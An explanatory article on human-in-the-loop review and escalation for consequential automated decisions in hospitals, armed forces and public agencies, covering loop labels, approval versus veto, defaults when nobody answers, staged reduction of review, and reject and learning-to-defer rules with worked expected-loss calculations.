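# Human-in-the-loop triage and escalation in clinical, defence and public-service AI

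## What human-in-the-loop triage and escalation are

Human-in-the-loop triage and escalation let a person intervene before an automated system's output causes serious harm. Software sorts cases or proposes actions, and rules determine which cases a person must review, who reviews them, and what happens in the meantime. Hospitals use these arrangements to read scans, armed forces to approve targets, and public agencies to decide whom to investigate or whose payments to stop. In each setting, the concern is consequential actions, meaning those that can seriously harm someone and are hard or impossible to undo, such as a strike, a treatment, a missed referral, or a stopped benefit.

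### From a mammogram to a recall

In southwest Sweden, for example, two radiologists normally read every breast-screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of another routine, in which a software score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram.

The software rates each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. It sends examinations scored 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those scored 10 to two, the second of whom sees the first's conclusion. Each radiologist knows the score from the start but first examines the images unaided. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then looks again with the software's marks on suspicious spots. Uncertain findings can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassess them and decide together. A radiologist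 always decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or clear her, although the investigators instructed radiologists to recall anyone in the top 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false.

Each reading in this chain is a checkpoint, where a person can still change or stop what happens next, and the radiologist doing the reading is the reviewer. Sorting by score is triage, which means ordering cases by urgency or risk to decide which get human attention, from whom and in what order. In the trial, 92% of the examinations had scores that called for one reader. Deferral means the system leaves a case to a person instead of deciding it. It was the fallback in the trial when the software produced no score, as happened for 306 of 39,996 examinations, which went through the usual reading without AI. Escalation passes a case upward or sideways to someone with more competence or authority,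 with a time limit for the answer. The consensus meeting is a sideways escalation, and a woman who came for routine screening can wait for its outcome. When a case is more urgent, designers must also choose a default on silence, which is what the system does if no person answers before the deadline.

A mistaken all-clear is more dangerous than a needless recall. The recall causes a woman worry and extra tests, but those tests correct the mistake. After a mistaken all-clear, the clinic has no particular reason to look again until the next screening round. The Swedish programme invites most women every 18 months to two years, so a missed cancer can grow until the next round or until the woman notices a lump.

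### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials usually describe a person's place in the decision process, or loop, with three labels. A human is *in the loop* if a person must approve each action, *on the loop* if a person watches and can stop the system, and *out of the loop* if no person takes part at the time of action. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase already in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human inside the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch applied the three labels to weapons in 2012, distinguishing robots that use force only on a human command, robots that an operator can override, and robots that need no human input.

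The first two labels differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval, whereas with a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless someone vetoes the action in time. The labels convey very little beyond this difference.

Human reviewers in the loop can have very different amounts of time to decide. A Swedish radiologist who reads 50 examinations an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume when they estimate workload, has 72 seconds for each. The operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, has much less. The software detects and tracks the projectile, and the operator must certify the target before the gun fires hundreds of rounds, in a window that DiNapoli notes is typically small. A former operator he quotes described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon,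 at a pace close to the limits of human reaction. Both people are in the loop by the usual definition, though some critics would say the C-RAM operator is not. The advocacy group ARI has proposed a minimum of five seconds, still far less than the radiologist has, between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement that follows. Below that minimum, ARI would presume human judgment unreliable in many operations.

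DiNapoli's broader complaint is that the labels set no minimum standard of quality, so a person who isn't paying attention still counts as present. He cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who listed nine roles that a human in the loop might play. These include correcting errors, taking the blame, slowing the process down and preserving a job, and any of them would satisfy a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

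The label also depends on which process an observer is considering. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, because she steers and chooses when to switch the system on, but she is only on the loop for keeping speed and distance. People disagree more widely about military cases. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who merely gives the initial order as out of the loop, while the American jurist James Baker holds that a human is always in it in some way, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it. In the mammogram example, the radiologist is in the loop for the decision to recall. But the score determines whether an examination gets one reader or two without anyone's approval, and a single reader can correct this only by asking for a consensus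 meeting.

Another weakness of the labels is that they direct attention to the moment of use and away from design. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. People were steering the ship, and the Navy's first investigation blamed them. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely, a problem that asking whether a human was in the loop would not have revealed.

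DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should drop the phrase "in the loop" and instead require "meaningful human control" in targeting. But the phrase is well established. A 2024 White House framework forbids agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Such labels are useful shorthand for approval or veto, but they provide very little evidence that a system is safe without an account of what the person sees, how long they have and what they can do about it.

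### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had more precise terms for how people and machines share control long before the current debate. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with remotely controlled undersea vehicles, whose operators had to handle objects at a distance and often in murky water. In an experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around that time, an operator could record the steps for unscrewing a nut with a mechanical arm, start the whole sequence with one button, and take back control of the arm by pulling on the control stick, so control could pass back and forth within a single task.

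Sheridan and Verplank ranked ways of dividing work between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At the fifth level, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. These two levels correspond roughly to having a person "in the loop" and "on the loop". Above them, the computer acts first and the person may or may not hear about it afterwards. ICRAC, a group of scholars that campaigns on robotic weapons, adapts research of this kind in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

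*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The model was offered as a replacement for a single ladder of automation levels, which suggests that a task has one amount of automation and that every step up takes the same thing away from the person. Sheridan remarked the same year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

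In terms of the four stages, the Swedish software does much of the analysis, puts some pressure on the decision, and leaves the recall to people. It is therefore a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. C-RAM automates nearly all of the four stages, leaving one button for a person to press between the third and the fourth. The stages also show a situation that the loop labels miss, in which a person formally decides but depends on the machine for everything she knows about the case. Her approval is then only as good as the machine's analysis, unless she has another source to check it against.

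Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) had described one such change, a growing number of jobs that gave operators very high responsibility and very little to do. A reviewer on the loop can easily end up in such a job.

### Healthcare, defence and public services

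In healthcare, the pressure to automate comes partly from a shortage of skilled staff. Lång and colleagues note that many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading comfortably. The time available for a decision ranges from days in a screening programme to minutes for a patient who is deteriorating rapidly. Decisions also differ in how reversible they are. A clinic can cancel an unnecessary appointment, but it cannot undo an operation or recover the months that a missed tumour had to grow. Patients can usually ask questions, refuse a treatment or seek a second opinion, but this protects them less after an all-clear, because few people contest good news.

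In defence the pressure comes from speed. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told a Senate committee in 2020 that some systems should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, so that machines could take over what they do well and people could keep the ethically central decisions. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, describes command tasks as time-critical and life-or-death, with weapons approaching hypersonic speeds. It adds that no amount of training makes up for confusing displays. Waiting can also be deadly, because a rocket that nobody intercepts may kill the people it was aimed at. A planned strike can allow far more time for review than an incoming shell. Deaths from either are irreversible, and the person targeted has no chance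 to object, so only the reviewer can raise anything in that person's favour. ICRAC gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks hostile until a glance around shows that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. The reviewer needs time to look around, and must also be inclined to do so despite automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

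Public agencies use scores to put some cases first mainly because of volume. A benefits office has more claims than its staff can examine closely, and a child-protection service has more reports than it can visit at once. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says human oversight of automated decisions requires at least one person to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene (EDPS, 2025). This oversight can happen before deployment as well as during operation. Agencies often have days or weeks for an ordinary benefit decision and set many of their own deadlines, but a child in immediate danger needs a faster response. An office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but repayment does not undo an eviction that happened in between. Unlike people affected by defence decisions, claimants can often appeal. That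 right is of little use to someone who never learns that software flagged the case or cannot find out why, and a young child can hardly use it at all.

These differences mean that no one design suits all three sectors. A one-day pause does little harm in most benefit cases but would make C-RAM useless. But the same two questions apply in every sector: does the person get involved before the harm occurs, and can they change the outcome?

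A system may involve a person before harm occurs but give them little chance to change the outcome, or the reverse. The C-RAM operator acts before the gun fires but has hardly any time to find a reason not to fire. A tribunal that restores a benefit may have the full file, ample time and the power to overturn the decision, but hear the case only after the family has lost its home. Duke Health's *Comment* on the oversight of medical AI summarises an argument by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen that involving a clinician is not enough by itself. They argue that the clinician also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge its recommendation and a practical ability to intervene. They wrote about medicine, but the conditions also make sense in other fields, and a reviewer needs all four. An officer may understand a targeting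 system and have the authority to refuse its recommendation, but lack the time to do so. A caseworker may have an afternoon to review a file but no authority to depart from the score.

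## Which actions must wait for a person

Reviewers with enough knowledge, time and authority are scarce, so designers have to choose which actions need review. A hospital that made doctors approve every appointment reminder would leave them less time to check prescriptions. The choice depends mainly on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon it would happen.

Severity is the worst total harm an action could plausibly do to everyone it affects. Reversibility depends on whether someone can undo the harm, how difficult that would be, and whether anyone would notice in time to try. For example, a wrongly cancelled appointment is easy to restore, but only if the patient phones or turns up. Time to harm covers both how soon a mistaken action does permanent damage and how long the case can wait before the delay itself does damage. Severity and reversibility determine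 whether an action is consequential, and time to harm determines what kind of check is possible.

Existing schemes use similar criteria. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on automated software security, lists consequence, reversibility and time-criticality, and adds how easily someone can verify the action and how exposed it is to an adversary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) summarises Singapore's model framework for AI agents, which calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

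The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is binding on federal agencies, sorts systems into four levels by their effects, from usually reversible and brief to usually irreversible and permanent. In the 2023 edition, systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, but human involvement still increases with the level.

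Agencies find a system's level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A human must decide once a system reaches Level III, which starts at 51%, or about 87 points. The questions on impact are worth only 52 points, so a system with the worst possible answers on impact still needs another 35 from other questions, such as those on its data and algorithm. Good mitigation measures can also cut the score by 15%, which would lower a 55% score to about 47%, below Level III. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. The rule would be safer if one grave, irreversible harm were enough to set the level.

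Actions need separate ratings, even within one system. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework that matches oversight to risk, gives clinical decision support as an example of where a human should be in the loop. But the same hospital software may both send reminders and recommend chemotherapy, which need very different checks.

### Four tiers of review

A simple rule has four tiers, illustrated here with hypothetical examples.

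| Tier | Hospital | Armed force | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and log | Send an appointment reminder | Route an unarmed drone around a storm | Acknowledge a claim |
| Act unless vetoed | Book an urgent scan for the next day | Fire at an incoming rocket | Renew a benefit at its current rate |
| Wait for one approval | Change the dose of a regular medicine | Strike an unoccupied radar site | Reduce a benefit |
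| Wait for two independent approvals | Start high-dose chemotherapy | Carry out a planned strike on an occupied building | Ask a court to remove a child from home |

The more severe and irreversible an action is, the lower it sits in the table, but urgency can move it back up. Firing at a rocket is therefore in the second tier, and a child in immediate danger needs a faster route than two approvals and a court application.

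When there is no time to approve an action as it happens, people have to exercise judgment earlier. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The directive exempts from these approvals some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. Those systems still go through ordinary testing and approval, but their operators have very little time to correct a mistake, which seems a reason for more scrutiny in advance.

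Two approvals add much less protection than they seem to if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose that one case in five is hard, and that each reviewer misses half the errors in hard cases and none in easy ones. Each then misses 10% of errors overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss only 1%, but here both miss a quarter of the errors in hard cases, or 5% of all errors. Ghanem applies this reasoning to software that writes code and software that checks it. The probability that both fail equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between their failures, which measures how much they fail on the same cases. He proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. A result of 1 indicates independence, and the example gives 5.

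The second reviewer should reach a view before seeing the first one's answer, preferably from different evidence. In the Swedish mammography trial, however, the second radiologist saw the first's conclusion. Ghanem notes that models trained on similar data tend to share errors, so a second AI model may not help much. The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification requires separate verification, but both people can still rely on the same poor photograph.

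### Approval and veto

Under approval, the software proposes an action and gives a reviewer the evidence for it. The reviewer accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and the action goes ahead only after acceptance. Under veto, the software announces the action and starts a timer. The action goes ahead when the timer runs out unless the reviewer stops it first.

A veto therefore needs an interval before the action, but some systems described as having a veto don't provide that interval. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) studied 41 people who worked with four simulated drones to classify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the "consent" condition, the software selected a label and the participant had to confirm it. In the "veto" condition, the software applied the label first and the participant could change it afterwards. A late correction may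 be good enough for a label on a map if nobody has acted on the label, but it can't reverse a shot that has already been fired.

Requiring a reviewer's approval and giving the reviewer a veto can produce the same results while the reviewer is present and attentive. If the reviewer is absent, a system that needs approval blocks every action under review, including urgent treatment, while a system that acts unless vetoed carries them all out, including mistakes.

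When a reviewer is busy, cases that need approval pile up, and the reviewer may start accepting them without reading them. Bengio and colleagues report that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, have identified this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of confirmation prompts. Under veto, the time to object runs out on cases that nobody has opened, and the log may record them as if someone had reviewed them and not objected. Designers can prevent this by logging whether the reviewer opened the case. Rebensky and colleagues summarise earlier drone research in which performance improved most when the software required the operator's consent. With more automation, operators could slack off and learn of problems too late.

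As users gain experience, they may also move from approving each action to stepping in only when they want to stop one. Anthropic's measurements of its own agents, which Bengio and colleagues describe, suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often. This may be a sensible use of attention when actions are reversible, but it is much riskier when a single action that nobody has reviewed can do permanent harm.

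If the reviewer loses connection, a system that needs approval stops, but a system that acts unless vetoed keeps going and nobody can stop it. Designers can avoid this by treating a lost connection as a veto. For example, the 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense directive, since replaced, required that if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

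### What to do when nobody answers

Approval and veto build in opposite defaults on silence, and a short calculation helps to choose between them. Let *p* be the probability that the action is warranted, *A* the loss from wrongly holding back, and *B* the loss from wrongly acting. Holding back does harm only when the action was warranted, so its expected loss is *pA*. Acting does harm only when the action was unwarranted, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Acting is the better default when

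*pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *B*/*A* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.9, acting is better while *B* is less than nine times *A*, but at *p* = 0.5 it is better only while *B* is less than *A*.

Suppose software is 90% confident that a patient needs a higher dose of a blood-pressure drug, but it is night and no doctor answers. If the patient does need it, waiting until morning does little harm, say 1 unit. If the patient doesn't, the higher dose could cause a fall, say 20 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.9 units from waiting (0.9 × 1) and 2 units from raising the dose (0.1 × 20), so the software should wait.

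In an emergency, failing to act can do more harm than acting wrongly. An implanted defibrillator gives a shock when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, without waiting for approval. A needless shock is painful, but a patient who doesn't get a needed one can die within minutes. If a death counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless shock as 10, giving the shock is better whenever the probability that it is needed exceeds about 1%.

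Holding is similarly dangerous when a missile may be approaching a base. Suppose the missile would kill 20 people, and the software is 90% confident that the object is a missile. If the alternative is a friendly jet with a crew of two, holding leads to 18 deaths on average and firing leads to 0.2. This is the argument for a setting such as the automatic mode of Patriot, an American air-defence system. But if the alternative is an airliner with 200 people aboard, firing leads to 20 deaths on average, so holding is better at the same confidence. A default that makes sense in empty airspace may therefore be wrong near a civilian air route.

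*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* offers the simpler rule of assigning final authority according to which error is worse. It gives humans authority over nuclear launches, where a false alarm is worse, and machines authority to shut down reactors, where a missed danger is worse. But this rule leaves out the probability that the action is warranted. If wrongly acting does five times as much harm as wrongly holding back, the rule favours holding back even when that probability is 0.9 and acting has the lower expected harm. The omission matters little for a nuclear launch, because a mistaken one would be so harmful that no realistic level of confidence could justify launching without a human response.

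The calculation assumes that confidence is calibrated, so that 90% of the cases given 90% confidence are right. If only 70% are, the limit on *B* drops from nine times *A* to about 2.3 times *A*. The loss from waiting can also grow, so a dose that can wait until morning might not be able to wait the whole weekend. There may also be options besides acting and holding. A ward can observe a patient more often until a doctor answers, and a benefits office can keep paying while someone investigates.

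### Decisions made before the formal decision

A rule that makes consequential actions wait for a person's approval should cover closing a case, declining to investigate and removing someone from a waiting list. The rule can easily miss these decisions because they look like inaction, but closing a patient's case on the software's advice is consequential if the patient has cancer. If an all-clear needs approval and nobody gives it, the case should stay open. Approving every all-clear is a lot of work in screening, where most people are healthy, which is the main argument for letting software clear some cases alone. A clinic that allows this needs another way to find the software's mistakes, such as having a radiologist review a random sample of cleared cases.

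A series of small steps can also avoid triggering the rule. If software raises a dose by 5% a day, the dose roughly doubles in two weeks, yet a rule that requires approval for increases above 10% never applies. An agency's software might ask a claimant for a document, record that none arrived, mark the claim incomplete and suspend payment, each step a routine result of the last. It is better to measure the total change since a person last approved the case, and to treat the suspension as a consequential action however routine the earlier steps were.

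Reviewing every step is hardly practical when software takes hundreds of them. Bengio and colleagues describe alternatives, including reviewing the plan before it starts and grouping actions so that people can reverse them together. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an initial consent screen does not let people intervene while an agent is working. It proposes logging low-risk data reads and requiring fresh approval for payments, deletions and other high-consequence steps. How many prompts to show remains unresolved, since too many lead to mechanical approval, and with too few, a prompt may come after the irreversible step.

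Rankings are harder to deal with because no single step seems to cause the harm. Suppose a child-protection service receives 300 reports in a week and can visit 40 families. Software ranks the reports, and a manager approves each visit, starting from the top of the list. The family ranked 180th gets no visit, even though nobody decided against one. Requiring a manager's approval for each visit protects families from unnecessary visits, but it doesn't help children whose reports were ranked too low.

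According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support a decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final one. Similarly, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

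A law, rather than software, may commit an official to an action. *Robodeport or surveillance fantasy?*, a study of visa cancellation in Australia, distinguishes automated processes, which use technology, from automatic ones, in which the law requires cancellation and leaves the official no discretion. An official may process an automatic cancellation entirely by hand and still be unable to prevent it.

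In military operations, launching a weapon may commit people to an attack well before it strikes. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that talk of humans "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, and that the critical human role is to authorise force before deployment. This is persuasive for a weapon that nobody can recall, but less so for one that searches for hours, because civilians may enter the area after the authorisation. The 2023 U.S. Department of Defense directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

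The checkpoint therefore belongs before the step that commits people in practice. Designers can find that step by working backwards from the harm to the last point where a reviewer could realistically refuse and the refusal would still prevent the harm. For the family ranked 180th, that point comes before the service fills its 40 visits. A supervisor could look through the lower-ranked reports first, and caseworkers could visit a few of those families at random to learn what the ranking misses.

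### Reducing review in stages

A new system has no track record in the setting where people will use it, so a cautious organisation starts by reviewing every case and reviews fewer as evidence accumulates that the system is reliable. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot follows this approach, which Bengio and colleagues call graduated autonomy.

It takes many error-free cases to show that serious errors are rare. If the true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. An organisation that finds no serious errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

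Reviewers who see the software's recommendation first may agree with it out of habit, which makes the software's record look better than it is. At least some reviewers should judge the case before seeing the recommendation, and supervisors can insert proposals they know are wrong to test whether reviewers catch them. The record should also include enough rare and difficult cases, because thousands of easy ones show very little about how the software handles the rest.

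Each reduction in review needs its own evidence:

- **From two approvals to one:** The first reviewer alone catches the inserted errors, and an independent second reviewer finds no serious errors that the first missed over a long series of real cases.
- **From approval to veto:** The record shows that acting is the better default when nobody answers, and drills show that reviewers can stop an action in time. If wrongly acting costs 100 times as much as wrongly holding back, *p* must exceed about 99%, which takes roughly 300 cases without an unwarranted action.
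- **From veto to act and log:** Reviewers rarely have good reason to stop an action, and later checks show that staff find and reverse the remaining mistakes before they do lasting harm. Random checks continue, because otherwise the organisation would stop learning about errors.

A system that has performed well may do worse when conditions change. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested rules that let software act only when its confidence was high enough. The rules worked well when the main problem was missing data. But on film ratings from a later period than the training data, a confidence measure based on the number of past observations did no better than choosing at random when to hold back. Film ratings are very different from medical data, but the cause of the failure, older data that no longer describe the present, can also occur in hospitals.

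Organisations should restore fuller review when the system or its surroundings change substantially. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells agencies to reassess a system when its functions or scope change, and suggests more frequent reviews for high-volume systems and those at Levels III and IV.

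Some track records take too long to build. Errors in mammogram all-clears may not appear until the next screening round, so a clinic that reduces review after three good months has little evidence that its all-clears were correct. An armed force that carries out 50 planned strikes a year on occupied buildings would need 60 years to collect 3,000 cases, and would replace the software many times in that time. Simulations could reveal faults sooner, but the force could not build a long enough record of real strikes to justify removing the second approval.

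## Deciding which cases go to a person

An organisation that lets software decide some cases alone needs a rule for sending the others to a reviewer. Most such rules start from the software's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and weigh the expected harm of accepting its answer against the resources a human review would take.

### Chow's reject rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for character-recognition machines in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper (both reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). A page reader can reject a doubtful character, leaving it for a rescan or for a person to inspect. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a fixed threshold, because no other policy produces fewer rejections at the same error rate. He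 added that avoiding one error usually takes more than one rejection, since the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly.

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) explains that the threshold depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection. Let *p* now be the probability that the system's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, and *r* the loss from a review. Letting the answer stand has an expected loss of *pL*, so the system should decline to decide when *pL* > *r*, or *p* > *r*/*L*. If *L* is 100 and *r* is 2, it should decline whenever *p* exceeds 2%.

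Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how many cases the rule can send to a person. Every case sent has a chance of error above the threshold, so the share sent can't exceed the system's overall error rate divided by the threshold. If a system is wrong in 1% of all cases and sends those with a chance of error above 2%, it will send at most half of all cases.

The cost of a review is often hard to state. It may also vary from case to case, since waking a specialist at night costs more than asking one at noon, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this variation. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Franc, Průša and Voráček discuss alternatives that don't require specifying the cost. One is to cap the share of cases the system may decline, which *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends when the main constraint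 is how fast people can review the declined cases.

### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

Chow's rule has no separate term for the chance that the person gets the case wrong too. If the reviewer errs with probability *h*, a review has an expected cost of *r* + *hL*, and the system should defer when

*pL* > *r* + *hL*, or equivalently *p* > *h* + *r*/*L*.

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) use a cost of the same form in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, with a fixed fee for consulting an expert plus a penalty if the expert is wrong. With *r* = 2, the thresholds are:

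| Loss from an error (*L*) | Defer above, if the reviewer never errs | Defer above, if the reviewer errs in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 5.02% |

As the stakes rise, the threshold for sending a case to a person approaches the reviewer's own error rate rather than zero. Suppose the system has a 3% chance of being wrong, the reviewer has a 5% chance, and an error means a loss of 1,000 units. Letting the system's answer stand gives an expected loss of 30 units. Sending the case to the reviewer gives 52, of which 50 come from the reviewer's mistakes. High stakes alone therefore don't justify sending a case to a reviewer who is more likely than the system to get it wrong.

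The formula assumes that the reviewer's answer replaces the system's. A reviewer who checks the system's answer can do better than either would alone. If she catches half of its errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct answers, then at *L* = 1,000 review is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 2.4%, less than half the threshold in the table. The share of errors that reviewers actually catch depends on the people doing the review and cannot be derived from the formula.

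The formula also assumes that *h* is the same for every case. Cases that are hard for the software are often hard for people too, so a radiologist who errs on 5% of ordinary scans may err on far more of those the software refers. An organisation that measures *h* on ordinary cases will then expect too much from review.

### Learning to defer

A better rule would compare how often the software and the reviewer err on each kind of case. Suppose a hospital has 100 blurred scans, on which the software errs 20% of the time and the radiologist 30%. It also has 100 sharp scans of patients with complicated histories, on which the software errs 10% of the time and the radiologist, who has read the notes, 2%. The software alone makes 30 errors. If the radiologist reads the blurred scans, on which the software is less confident, the total rises to 40. If the radiologist reads the sharp scans instead,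 it falls to 22.

Learning to defer is a method for finding such differences. It trains the predictor and the routing rule together on past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel compared it with ordinary rejection for three types of decision-maker. At each deferral rate, the system trained to defer was more accurate and achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The best versions also outperformed both the decision-maker alone and the software alone. With ordinary rejection, the first 10% of cases the system passed on were hardly a better choice than the last 10%.

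Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) restates their version. The software gives each possible answer a score and gives deferring a score too. On each training case, the algorithm raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the deferral score if the expert was right. In use, the system defers when the deferral score is the highest. If training succeeds perfectly, the system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software's best answer. This is the formula above with no penalty for review (*r* = 0) and an *h* that varies from case to case.

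The method needs data that many organisations don't have. Training normally requires every expert's answer on every case, including easy ones that nobody would otherwise show to an expert. DeSalvo and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by picking one expert at random for each case and consulting that expert only when the answer would help choose between the routing rules still under consideration. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of the expert queries.

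### CoDoC and later clinical systems

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, was an early clinical test of the idea. It leaves the diagnostic software unchanged and learns when to rely on it and when to defer to a clinician. For each past case, it needs the software's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis, but not the image. On records from a British breast-screening programme, where two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial systems.

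A 2025 paper on liver scarring, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, discusses CoDoC and applies a similar principle to CT scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the software was better at early scarring. A decision model that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%, and its diagnoses were about as good as those of a specialised ultrasound test of liver stiffness.

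Another approach accounts for uncertainty in the system's diagnosis. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) tested this in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. For fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for learning to defer without the uncertainty information. Both scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are right.

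These results show that software and clinicians make different mistakes and that a routing rule can exploit the difference. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a working clinic, because CoDoC's evaluation used decisions that clinicians had already made while reading the full range of cases. A clinician who received only the deferred cases would see a different mix and might judge them differently.

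### Clearing, reviewing and fast-tracking

Missing a disease is usually much worse than making a needless referral, but a single threshold treats all errors as equally bad. Many designs therefore use two thresholds on the estimated probability of disease. The system clears patients below the lower one, refers those above the upper one straight to a specialist, and sends those in between to a reviewer.

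Suppose that a missed disease carries a loss of 1,000 units, a needless referral 20 and a review 2, and let *q* be the probability that the patient has the disease. The expected loss is 1,000*q* for clearing the patient and 20(1 − *q*) for referring them. If the reviewer is perfect, the system should clear patients when *q* is below 0.2%, refer them when it is above 90%, and send the rest to the reviewer.

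Now suppose the reviewer misses 5% of diseased patients and refers 5% of healthy ones. The expected cost of a review is then 2 + 50*q* + (1 − *q*). The lower threshold rises only to about 0.3%, but the upper one falls from 90% to about 25%. A patient with a 50% chance of disease is now better off going straight to the specialist, because the reviewer might wrongly send her home. The fast track is therefore useful for some uncertain cases as well as obvious ones.

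*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a standard way to find both thresholds, which is to choose the pair with the lowest total cost on past data. *MOBA* (2019) notes that this requires someone to assign a number to every outcome, including correct decisions. Hospitals and agencies rarely agree on these numbers. Any threshold they set still implies some view of the costs, and writing the numbers down at least lets others object to them.

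### Why calibration matters

Thresholds based on costs work only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a system clears 10,000 patients whose average estimated risk is 0.2%. If the estimates are calibrated, about 20 of them have the disease. If the true average is 1%, about 100 do, but the system's output is the same in both cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class to reduce the effect of those errors.

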